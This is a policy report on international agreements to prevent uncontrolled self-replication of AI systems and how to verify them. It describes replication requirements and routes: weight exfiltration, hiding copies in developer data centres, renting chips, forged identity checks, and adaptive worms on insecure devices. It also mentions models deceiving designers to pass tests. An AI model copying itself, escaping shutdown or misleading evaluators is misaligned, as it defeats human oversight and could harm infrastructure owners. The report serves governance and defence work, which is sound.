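# International agreements to prevent uncontrolled replication of AI systems, and how to verify them

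## What uncontrolled replication is and why it crosses borders

Uncontrolled replication occurs when an AI system makes running copies of itself that no authorised person approved or can reliably stop. Scientists, campaigners and some governments want an international agreement to prevent it. Such an agreement has to specify what states promise about their AI developers, computers and networks, and how each state can check that the others comply.

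Uncontrolled replication is part of a broader concern that policy documents call loss of control. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, as quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), uses that term only for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". Replication can lead to this because shutting down one machine does little if copies are running on others. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect loss of control, notes that nobody had confirmed a real case by June 2026.

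### Models, weights and computing power

A trained AI model is a file containing a very long list of numbers, called model weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), which the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) wrote for Congress, describes weights as a subset of the model's parameters. Engineers state a model's size in parameters, but the difference rarely matters.

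Training is the expensive process that sets a model's weights. Inference means running the finished model to get output, and an escaped copy needs only inference to keep going. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight models. Most developers of frontier models, the most capable at a given time, keep the weights to themselves and let customers use the model only over the internet.

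Training and inference both use compute, or computing power. The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations in it, each called a FLOP. The International AI Safety Report estimates that the largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Most of the chips that do this work are graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform many calculations at once. Analysts express a mixed stock of AI chips in "H100-equivalents", using Nvidia's H100 GPU as the standard unit. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, so a single one would need about 3,000 years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP.

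Running a model takes far less arithmetic than training it, and the first obstacle is often memory. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some frontier models may have more than 5 trillion parameters. In a common format that uses two bytes per parameter, a model of that size takes up 10 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding one copy takes about 125 of them. A model with 9 billion parameters takes up 18 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming computer. Compression shrinks both models, but the larger one still needs far more memory, and this difference largely determines where a copy can hide.

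### Which copying counts

Developers routinely copy their models. A popular chatbot runs as many identical instances, and software starts more when demand rises, usually without a human checking each one. This is ordinary copying, because people approved the arrangement and can shut it down.

Authorized and uncontrolled replication are harder to tell apart when an AI agent, rather than an engineer, deploys the copies. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent putting a complete working replica of itself (weights, application code and the software environment it runs in) onto other machines without human supervision. In one of its test settings, the agent must spread inference work evenly across a group of machines. This task plainly allows it to start some copies. But if the operator intended ten and the agent starts an eleventh, whether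 it has broken a rule depends on instructions that perhaps nobody wrote down.

Uncontrolled replication differs from recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build more capable successors, though writers often conflate the two. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes self-improvement as the point at which AI can both perfect and propagate itself. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists self-replication and self-improvement as separate sources of risk in its definition of loss of control, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) reproduces. Separating them seems right, because a model could install itself on a thousand computers without improving, and a company can use AI to design its next model without any uncontrolled copying. The two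 could still reinforce each other, since a large population of copies might use its resources to train a successor.

The closest existing parallel to uncontrolled AI replication is the computer worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine without human help. In 2017, the WannaCry worm disrupted critical infrastructure in 150 countries by exploiting a single software flaw, according to the security research blog cleverhans. A conventional worm like this stops spreading once the owners of the remaining machines have patched the flaw. A worm with a language model inside can look for different weaknesses on each new machine, so no single patch stops it. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes such a worm, which starts with no assumptions about the network's layout or flaws.

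A person may release a self-replicating AI system on purpose. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes that case from one in which an AI agent copies itself on its own initiative. Both are uncontrolled replication as defined above. Deliberate release counts because a criminal who launches a worm is not an authorised person and may be unable to stop it.

### What a replicating system needs

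Researchers began trying to measure this in 2023, when the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, a US non-profit, named it autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). The team later became a separate organisation, METR. The team's report, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, by Kinniment, Koba Sato and colleagues, counts a system as capable of ARA to the extent that it can do four things by itself. It can make money, through freelance work or crime. It can turn money or other resources into more computing power. It can install its own weights and scaffolding (the surrounding program that lets a model run commands and use tools) on new systems, and improve itself. And it can recognise when a strategy is failing and try another.

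The team deliberately left escaping from the developer off that list. They wanted a threshold that would still be useful after a theft or a leak, when the system could already get its own weights. Their underlying worry was that the danger would be hard to bound, because a developer can test what one copy does in an afternoon much more easily than predict what a million copies might do over several years, when they can buy more hardware, retrain themselves and pay people to help. Agents in 2023 managed only the easiest of the team's twelve tasks. By May 2026, models had copied themselves from server to server in a test, although Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* stresses that researchers had told them to and had deliberately made the target systems vulnerable.

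A second division, and the more useful one for drafting rules, comes from Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, in *RepliBench*, a set of tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute. A system that is to replicate in the wild needs:

1. Resources, meaning the money or computing power for new copies. The tests include opening a cloud-computing account and getting past an identity check with a forged photograph and document.
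2. Its own weights, which it may have to extract from a guarded environment, for instance when the file is encrypted.
3. A machine on which to run them. The system has to install a working copy there, and the copy has to be able to do the same in its turn.
4. Lasting access to that machine, so that the copy keeps running and stays out of human hands for a long time.

In announcing the tests on its *RepliBench* page, the AI Security Institute reasons that a model that cannot do all the component tasks probably cannot replicate, while a model that can do every one of them might still fail to combine them. An agreement could therefore stop a system from replicating by denying it any one of the four requirements. Sometimes, however, one or two are already met. An open-weight model meets the second on the day of release, because its weights are public.

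### Three routes

In the first route, the copies stay in the developer's data centres. A frontier model starts extra copies of itself on the company's own chips, among the legitimate ones, and uses them for something nobody asked for. The weights, machines and electricity are already there, so the only difficulty is keeping the copies running unnoticed. The developer is best placed to notice them, together with the cloud company if the developer rents its servers. Outsiders would see almost nothing because, as Bollinger and colleagues point out, companies hold the most telling traces, such as internal logs and records of a model's activity. The developer can also switch the copies off, but this is harder than it sounds. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), a company can turn off individual servers, but a strong system runs across many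 of them and has no single off switch. Of the three routes, this is probably the easiest to end and the hardest for another country to know about.

On the second route, a frontier model's weights reach machines outside the developer's control. The model might send them out itself, or a thief could steal the file and run it. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, a rogue frontier system would have to get its weights out or recreate them, and may then need a lot of specialised equipment. It is hard to move ten terabytes unnoticed, and also hard to rent or steal a hundred or more data-centre chips.

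The developer may notice the model's weights being copied out. After that, the companies that rent out chips are best placed to detect the model. Bollinger and colleagues argue that frontier inference runs through a small number of cloud providers worldwide and that this is the most reliable point of detection now available. But their method relies mainly on traffic to companies that sell inference, and a model running its own weights on rented chips would send none. The company renting out the chips would have to become suspicious of the account, the payments or the pattern of work. The owner of the machines, or a government with power over the owner, can switch them off, but the original developer can only ask. If copies are spread over several organisations, no party has the authority to shut them all down, a situation that *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes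 as a shadow population that outlives the task it was built for. If the machines belong to a criminal group or a hostile state, the owner may not want to stop the model.

The third route needs no frontier model or data centre, because a small open-weight model spreads across poorly secured devices such as television boxes and smart ovens. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman (2026) consider this possible within months. Today's small models can carry out many of the steps but not yet the whole process. Cheap hardware can run such a model, though slowly. Nolan reports that Anthropic's researchers ran a model of 26 billion parameters split across 15 Android TV boxes, each with 4 gigabytes of memory and a price of about $55. Nolan also quotes a sceptic, the software executive Gregory Kurtzer,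 who objects that the target machines in the test of spreading had no password or login at all.

Hardly anyone can observe this third kind of spread, because no company runs the model. The owner of a television box might find it sluggish, and an internet provider or a security firm might see odd traffic. If the worm downloads its weights from a public website each time, the site's operator could notice and block it, but Zhou and Freeman point out that the worm could instead carry the weights with it. No one could shut it off centrally, so millions of device owners would have to act, most of whom don't think of appliances such as ovens as computers. The worm would at least spread slowly. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to double over days, while a conventional worm can double in minutes. Even so, with a doubling time of three days and nothing to stop it, one infected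 device would become a million in two months.

### Why one country's rules leave a gap

A national law binds developers, chip owners and retailers on the state's own territory. The United States can order an American company to shut down its servers, but it has no such power over a data centre abroad or television boxes in 150 countries. It also cannot decide alone which weights become public. China leads the world in open-weight models, according to USCC, so an American ban on publishing them would not apply to the leading suppliers.

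The cost of precautions widens the gap. Suppose two states are each deciding whether to hold their developers to strict precautions. Doing so costs a state *c* and lowers the risk for both states by an amount worth *b* to each. If *b* exceeds *c*, a state will act without any treaty. The difficult cases are those where *c* is between *b* and 2*b*. A state that acts alone then loses *c* − *b*. If both act, each gains 2*b* − *c*, but each would gain more if only the other acted.

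An agreement on uncontrolled replication has an advantage over most arms control agreements, because a state may want missiles but has little apparent reason to want copies of an AI model that it cannot stop. The burden comes from the precautions, which are slower releases, tighter security and closer monitoring of who rents computers. The likely breach is therefore a state letting its companies neglect these precautions, which is harder to detect from photographs than a missile silo.

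Some doubt that an agreement is necessary. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), although itself a survey of ways to check compliance, acknowledges that the United States might manage without one if it kept its lead through strong export controls on AI chips and very strong security around model weights. This is a serious argument for weights that are still private, since strong security makes them much less likely to reach foreign machines. It does not apply to small models whose weights are already public.

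States that want an agreement will also want verification, which means checking, without relying on trust, that a party does what it agreed to do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear programmes, checks that a state's declarations are both correct and complete. A declaration is correct if the declared material is what the state reported, and complete if there is no more of it elsewhere, which is much harder to establish. Legal powers may also go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows one member to demand a "challenge inspection" of another, but as of 2021 nobody had carried one out.

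Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, a 1987 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, inspectors could tell one type of missile from another by measuring the neutrons it gave off. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses this example to argue that AI does not yet have an equivalent measurement, one that experts on all sides would accept as proof of what a model may do. A copied model does need chips and electricity. Inspectors can count the chips and meter the electricity in a data centre, but not when the model runs on fifteen television boxes in separate homes.

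## What has been called for and agreed so far

No treaty forbids uncontrolled replication, and by early December 2026 no government had opened negotiations on one. Negotiators would have to start from voluntary statements and a few laws that address the subject indirectly. The clearest language from governments is in two texts they endorsed in 2023 and 2024, which mention replication explicitly. The main declarations of autumn 2026 cover control, testing and shutdown but do not use the word "replication".

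### How replication got onto the list

The Asilomar AI Principles of 2017 are an early text to address self-replicating AI. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, gathered researchers at Asilomar in California that January, and several thousand people later signed the 23 principles that came out of the meeting. The twenty-second principle is that AI systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in ways that could quickly raise their quality or number need strict safety and control measures. It covers only systems designed to do this, so a model that picked up the ability to replicate in ordinary training would fall outside it. The signatories called for precautions rather than a ban, and they did not provide for any way to check compliance.

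Seven years later, a smaller group called for a prohibition. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior Chinese and Western scientists. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from their second meeting, held in Beijing in March 2024, lists "red lines", which are behaviours or uses of AI that an agreement would forbid outright. The first is that AI must never "be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". Signatories include Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing.

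The clause covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability, so it ties replication to recursive self-improvement. It requires human assistance as well as approval. On a literal reading, a company that let an agent start ten copies unaided would breach the clause, even if the company had approved all ten. The words "able to" also extend the clause to what a system could do, whether or not it ever does it. Anyone turning the clause into law would have to settle these points.

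The Beijing scientists also outlined how to enforce their red lines, in more detail than the leaders who signed declarations in 2026. Governments would register AI models and training runs above set thresholds of compute or capability. An international audit would determine whether each country's rules met a global standard, and companies from countries that failed would lose access to global markets. Developers would have to show that their systems will not cross a red line, through tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. One of the red lines is that no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the others. This protects the other red lines because a model that could mislead them might pass a replication test by hiding what it can do.

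At a later Dialogue in Venice in September 2024, participants also proposed that developers demonstrate to their national authorities that a system will not cross the Beijing lines, and that states fund research into ways of verifying such claims, including claims by other states. In Shanghai in July 2025, participants called for red lines on behaviour that take into account both what a system can do and what it tends to do.

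None of these scientists could commit a government, but governments had begun to use similar language. In October 2023 the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, endorsed a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers under the Hiroshima process. The code's list of risks to assess includes models "making copies of themselves". In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union went further and recognised that a model could cause severe risks by evading human oversight. They gave as one example "autonomous replication and adaptation conducted without explicit human approval or permission". The signatories included the United States, Britain, India, Japan and South Korea. China did not sign, although six months earlier it had signed a vaguer declaration at Bletchley Park in Britain that mentions "unintended issues of control".

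The Seoul sentence is probably the best precedent for anyone drafting an agreement. It uses the researchers' own term, ARA, and makes human approval the test, much as the Beijing scientists did. It is weak because the ministers only recognised a risk and promised to work out thresholds at which risks would become severe. They left the rest to companies, each of which separately pledged at the same summit to set its own limits beyond which a risk would be "intolerable".

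### The campaign for a deadline

In September 2025 two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN General Assembly. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or Turing Award and 11 former heads of state and ministers. Some signatories work at the companies that an agreement would regulate, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer. The Chinese developer Z.ai has signed as an organisation.

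The 300 signatories urged governments to agree on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. The text they signed does not mention replication. In their answers to common questions, the organisers give many examples of possible red lines, including a ban on developing or deploying systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. They add that the campaign endorses no specific red line. It would therefore be wrong to cite the 300 as supporters of a ban on replication, although some of them also signed the Beijing statement. For verification, the organisers suggest an international technical body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and they think the existing network of national AI safety institutes could help.

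The organisers explained the choice of 2026 by citing a Google DeepMind evaluation in which experts forecast when AI systems would be able to replicate and spread on the internet by themselves. The earliest forecast was late 2025, and the median was 2027. Treaties usually take years to negotiate, so on those forecasts even a prompt start to negotiations would have been late.

The deadline is now less than four weeks away, and governments will almost certainly miss it. The organisers had also described a more modest result for the end of the year, in which either the UN General Assembly would take up a resolution welcoming a set of red lines and inviting negotiations, or a group of willing states would launch treaty negotiations in a joint ministerial statement. None of the declarations of 2026 does either. The organisers also hoped that a UN meeting in Geneva in July would agree on a list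 of clear and verifiable red lines. That meeting, the first session of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, brought together all 193 member states, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), but the leaders who issued a joint call two months later did not mention such a list.

The campaign did influence the discussion. Its organisers report contact with diplomats from more than twenty countries and six workshops in five countries, where participants repeatedly raised the same six areas of risk, including loss of control. Replication was not a separate item, which may help to explain why the texts that followed used the broader phrase "loss of control" instead of naming replication.

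### The declarations of autumn 2026

Events in the summer of 2026 gave governments a reason to act. During an OpenAI test, AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. FLI's president recounts in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) that the UN's scientific panel on AI then warned that current safeguards were "unravelling".

On 21 September, the same day as the panel's warning, a group of leaders headed by Norway and Finland issued a statement. The version on the Finnish president's website, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), lists 22 names from 20 states and the European Commission. The states include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The leaders' main point is that AI must remain under "human direction, oversight and control". They ask companies for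 mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and ask governments to share reports of serious incidents.

In the third request, the most important for verification, the leaders ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI passes capability thresholds. A threshold for replication would fit well, since researchers already test for the component skills. But the leaders named no capability, and exploring an institution commits nobody to building one. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by the following day, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Most frontier models come from the United States and China. The absence of a signature does not always mean opposition, since Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham,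 had said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20, the group of large economies.

On 23 September, the UN Security Council held a meeting on AI and heard from the chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. According to Aguirre, they called for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. Two of the three run companies whose models an agreement would cover. The Council can impose binding obligations on every member state, but a briefing creates none. Around the same time, Altman and Amodei also proposed on-site inspectors to test the safety of their systems, according to *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), by FLI's policy director.

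Campaigners concentrated on self-improvement. AI Safety Connect, a civil-society group, led a statement on recursive self-improvement on 24 September. Four days later Brakel repeated a demand by the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, that countries press companies to immediately limit self-improvement until researchers know how to make it safe. Brakel also wanted governments to invest in verification hardware, so that a later deal could include both China and the United States. The hardware would also be useful for a replication agreement. A limit on self-improvement would not prevent replication, because a model can copy itself unchanged, so an agreement based on the campaigners' wording would need to add replication.

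President Trump responded with a domestic agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he and a group of American AI companies signed on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is his administration's name for AI in general. The law firm Arnold & Porter describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards for internal controls to follow by 31 January 2027. The auditors could in principle look for unexplained copies of a model running on company chips, but the accord gives other states no right to the auditors' findings.

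The Paris Call, which President Macron of France presented on 9 November, is the most detailed of the autumn texts. Governments published it while signatures were still coming in. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and ten companies. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine states, with Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone joining Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Japanese company Sakana AI was no longer on the list, leaving nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. In the Canadian version, the signatories want urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch version adds the word "verification", but the Paris Call contains nothing else on checking between states.

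Its signatories say that a common evaluation framework should cover the risk of loss of control. Developers promise "fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control", including for models still in training or used only inside the company. This is the right promise for copies that stay in the developer's own data centres, and including internal use matters because a company may run a model for months before selling access to it. But the promise doesn't cover copies on stolen or rented machines, where uncontrolled replication is most dangerous, because those copies are by definition outside the developer's control.

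The Paris signatories also addressed two issues that earlier texts had mostly left out. They acknowledged the risk from people removing the safeguards of open-weight models, but wanted to keep the benefits of publishing weights. They also saw value in sharing timely information on "AI control incidents", both between companies and governments and among governments. A model starting to copy itself would presumably qualify, but the signatories did not define the term and agreed only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

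CeSIA complained that the Paris Call declaration is too weak. That seems fair, because it contains no shared risk limits (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

### The American and Chinese positions

An agreement without the United States and China would leave out the developers of the most capable models and of the best open-weight ones. The two countries disagree more about rules than about whether to hold talks.

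President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre. He says he is resisting new guardrails to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a news report on ChinaTechNews.com. Bessent, who leads the American side of the talks with China, has been more cooperative within those limits. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. Ten days later, he said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne.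 The administration is therefore willing to exchange information with China and to warn it of trouble, but it has not offered to limit what American companies may build or to have them inspected.

China's leaders speak more readily of control. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), an account from the state news agency Xinhua, reports that when President Xi Jinping met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The wording is close to that of the leaders' call in September, which China did not sign. Xi did not mention replication or say what checks China would accept. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Beijing courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. An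 agreement that restricted the publication of model weights would hinder that effort, in which China has a commercial and diplomatic interest.

The two governments nevertheless began a limited dialogue on AI in 2026. Trump and Xi agreed to start talks at a summit in Beijing in May. The dialogue is the first on AI between the two countries under the Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). It began on 20 September in Manhattan, where Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng alongside trade negotiations. Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. The two sides kept export controls on chips out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). That probably made it easier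 to agree on something, but it also left out chips, the one thing both governments can count.

China accepted within the week. After Xi's visit to Washington, both governments announced, in nearly identical words, a standing dialogue on AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026, also from ChinaTechNews.com). *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News, reported no major breakthroughs from the summit, though some analysts thought the working-level contacts were worth having. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

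A hotline is more relevant to uncontrolled replication than to most other AI risks. If an American model's weights turned up on servers in China, an early warning to officials there, who could have the servers switched off, might save days. But the warning might not be sent, because it would mean admitting that a company had lost control of its model or that someone had stolen it. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the public statements on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* offers an explanation for such gaps. Leaders can endorse cooperation, but unless each country has agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise follow-up, the endorsement "produces a channel rather than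 a process".

The September announcements had promised another round of the dialogue by November. The Shenzhen meeting was supposed to advance it, but the public accounts of that meeting do not describe a separate session on AI. They also differ on whether Trump and Xi reached an agreement about military AI. Bessent said the two had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and called it a major achievement. Xinhua's account reports Xi's remark about human control but no such agreement. If there was one, it extends a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. Both concern what armed forces deliberately delegate to machines, so neither would stop a civilian model from copying itself.

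US-China relations were also hardening over chips. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, with tariffs high on the agenda.

### Law that already binds

Few binding rules cover uncontrolled AI replication. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the first binding international treaty on AI. It requires its parties to keep AI systems compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The drafters kept it technology-neutral, and it has no provision on models that copy themselves.

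California has come closer with a law, adopted in September 2025, that requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to report critical safety incidents to the state. Loss of control over a model, or the theft or escape of its weights, counts as such an incident only if it kills or injures someone. A model that installed itself on a hundred servers without hurting anyone would not count on either ground. The developer might still have to report it if the model had deceived the developer to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

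The European Union's AI Act has the widest reach, because it applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The Act does not ban replication. Its preamble, which guides how the law is read but imposes no duties, includes the word "self-replicating" in a list of risks that legislators took almost unchanged from the G7 code of 2023. The Act does impose duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. These developers must test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

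A code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 makes those duties concrete. Companies may follow it to show that they comply with the Act, or find their own way to do so. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it, while Meta refused. Loss of control is one of four risks that every signatory must assess, and the code lists self-replication among the sources of that risk. Signatories must also make a first report to the Commission's AI Office within five days if a model's weights leave their systems without authorisation, whether a thief takes them or the model sends them out itself.

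The EU AI Act comes closest to verification of any of the texts so far. The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover. States outside the EU also gain something, since a developer that tightens its security for Europe will usually do so everywhere. But the Act exempts military and national security uses, and a laboratory in California or Hangzhou can stay outside it by keeping a model for its own research. No foreign government can ask the AI Office to inspect on its behalf.

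The stricter duties mostly don't apply to small models. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of training text. A model with 26 billion parameters, like the one Anthropic's researchers ran on television boxes, would therefore need about 64 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP. In 2024, Meta reported using about 15 trillion tokens for its Llama 3 models. The Commission can decide to place a smaller model in the systemic-risk class, but once the weights are public, withdrawing the model from the market does not remove the copies people have already downloaded.

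The 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime is useful against a person who deliberately releases a self-replicating model. It obliges some 80 states, including the United States but not China, to criminalise breaking into computers and disrupting them, and to help one another investigate. All of its core offences require intent, so a prosecutor could use them against someone who launched an AI worm but would struggle to use them against a developer whose model spread unintentionally.

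## Deciding what the agreement forbids and who must prevent it

To cover accidental spread as well as deliberate release, an agreement has to specify what it forbids and who must prevent it. The calls and declarations so far leave most of this open. On 2 December 2026, Fauchet (2026) was still asking in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* what the limits on AI should be, how to measure them, and whether companies, governments or an independent body should monitor compliance.

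### The act, the ability or the failure to guard

An agreement can forbid the act of copying, in which case a breach occurs when a system copies itself. If it forbids the ability to copy, a company is in breach as soon as it builds or releases a system that could copy itself. If it forbids carelessness, a company is in breach when it runs a capable system without adequate precautions, even if the system has not copied itself.

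Most existing rules concern what people do with AI. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, sorted 127 prohibitions from jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, a group that excludes the United States and China. They found 90 prohibitions on a use of AI, 24 on an ability and 13 on an outcome. They point out that a regulator can test for an ability before release, but can enforce a rule about uses or outcomes only after someone has broken it. With most products, the threat of a later fine still deters some violations. With replication, copies might already be running in a dozen countries when the fine arrives, and the fine would not stop them.

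This is an argument for forbidding the ability to self-replicate, as the Beijing scientists did with the words "able to". But that ability consists of skills that customers pay for. An agent that can rent a server, install a large model on it and keep it running has the skills of a competent system administrator. Models have already copied themselves between deliberately vulnerable servers in tests, so a literal ban could outlaw models that people now use, including open-weight ones that nobody can recall.

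A rule requiring precautions takes effect earlier than a ban on uncontrolled replication and is less restrictive than a ban on the ability to replicate. Long before any system spreads, an inspector can find that a company doesn't limit how many copies its agents may start, or that it lets those agents read the file containing the model's weights. But such a rule is vague, so honest engineers can disagree about how much monitoring is enough. A company may also do everything an inspector asks and still lose control of a model.

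An agreement can combine these targets. It can define uncontrolled replication as the outcome to prevent, require strict precautions when a test shows that a model is able to replicate itself, and treat failure to take those precautions as the breach. This is more complicated than a one-line ban, but it lets a government penalise a company before any copy escapes, without outlawing useful software.

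### Whether replication makes a good red line

In March 2025, members of a World Economic Forum council on the future of AI, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, proposed criteria for red lines in *AI red lines*. The members distinguish unacceptable uses of AI by people from unacceptable behaviours, which a system must not engage in even to satisfy a legitimate request. They say a good behavioural red line is clear enough to measure, forbids something obviously unacceptable, and applies in the same way across contexts, countries and times. One of their examples is "AI systems must not autonomously create copies of themselves".

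Replication is easier to define clearly than most other candidates for prohibition. A running copy occupies memory on a particular machine, where an inspector with access can find it. The council members contrast such cases with advice on weapons of mass destruction, which is hard to define because its effect depends on what the user already knows and intends. The word "autonomously" in their example is less clear, because it could cover even ordinary copying in the cloud and no instrument measures autonomy.

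A violation should cause severe harm if it is to be obviously unacceptable. A model that spreads through hospital computers meets this test, but an extra copy in the developer's own data centre does not, and few people outside the company would care about it. The agreement should therefore forbid copies that nobody can reliably stop, or that run on machines whose owners never agreed to them. A ban on copying in general would forbid mostly harmless things, and governments would soon stop taking it seriously.

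A ban on uncontrolled replication also seems likely to appeal to most governments, since none has an obvious reason to want a model it cannot stop. By contrast, the council members acknowledge that the law of defamation and discrimination varies from country to country. Two exceptions will still come up in any negotiation. Laboratories need to let models copy themselves for testing, and the agreement can allow this without much difficulty. Armed forces and intelligence agencies may want software that spreads through an enemy's networks. An exemption for them would be far more damaging, because a military worm containing a model can escape its owner's control just as a criminal's can.

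The council members add that a useful red line should be hard enough to comply with that developers need better engineering than a simple filter on the model's output. A ban on replication clearly meets this condition. A filter that blocks suspicious sentences does little to stop an agent with command-line access from copying itself, so the developer has to control which programs the agent may run, which machines it can reach and where the weights are stored.

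### A model clause and five cases

Suppose a drafter starts with the phrase that recurs in the calls and writes the following sentence, which is only an illustration:

> *Illustrative clause, first version:* No person may operate an AI system that makes running copies of itself without human approval.

It looks reasonable until someone applies it.

The first case is a cloud service that adds copies under load. A company sets its software to start more copies of a chatbot whenever waiting times rise, and one night it starts forty. An engineer approved this arrangement weeks earlier, but nobody approved those forty copies, so on a literal reading the company breaks the rule each time this happens. The clause therefore has to accept approval in advance, but it also has to require a limit, or one approval could cover any number of copies indefinitely.

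The agreement has to define "AI system" as the model together with the software around it. Otherwise, a company might argue that its scheduling software made the copies and the model had nothing to do with it. The definition also has to cover worms, in which a few lines of ordinary code may do the copying while the model only finds the next target.

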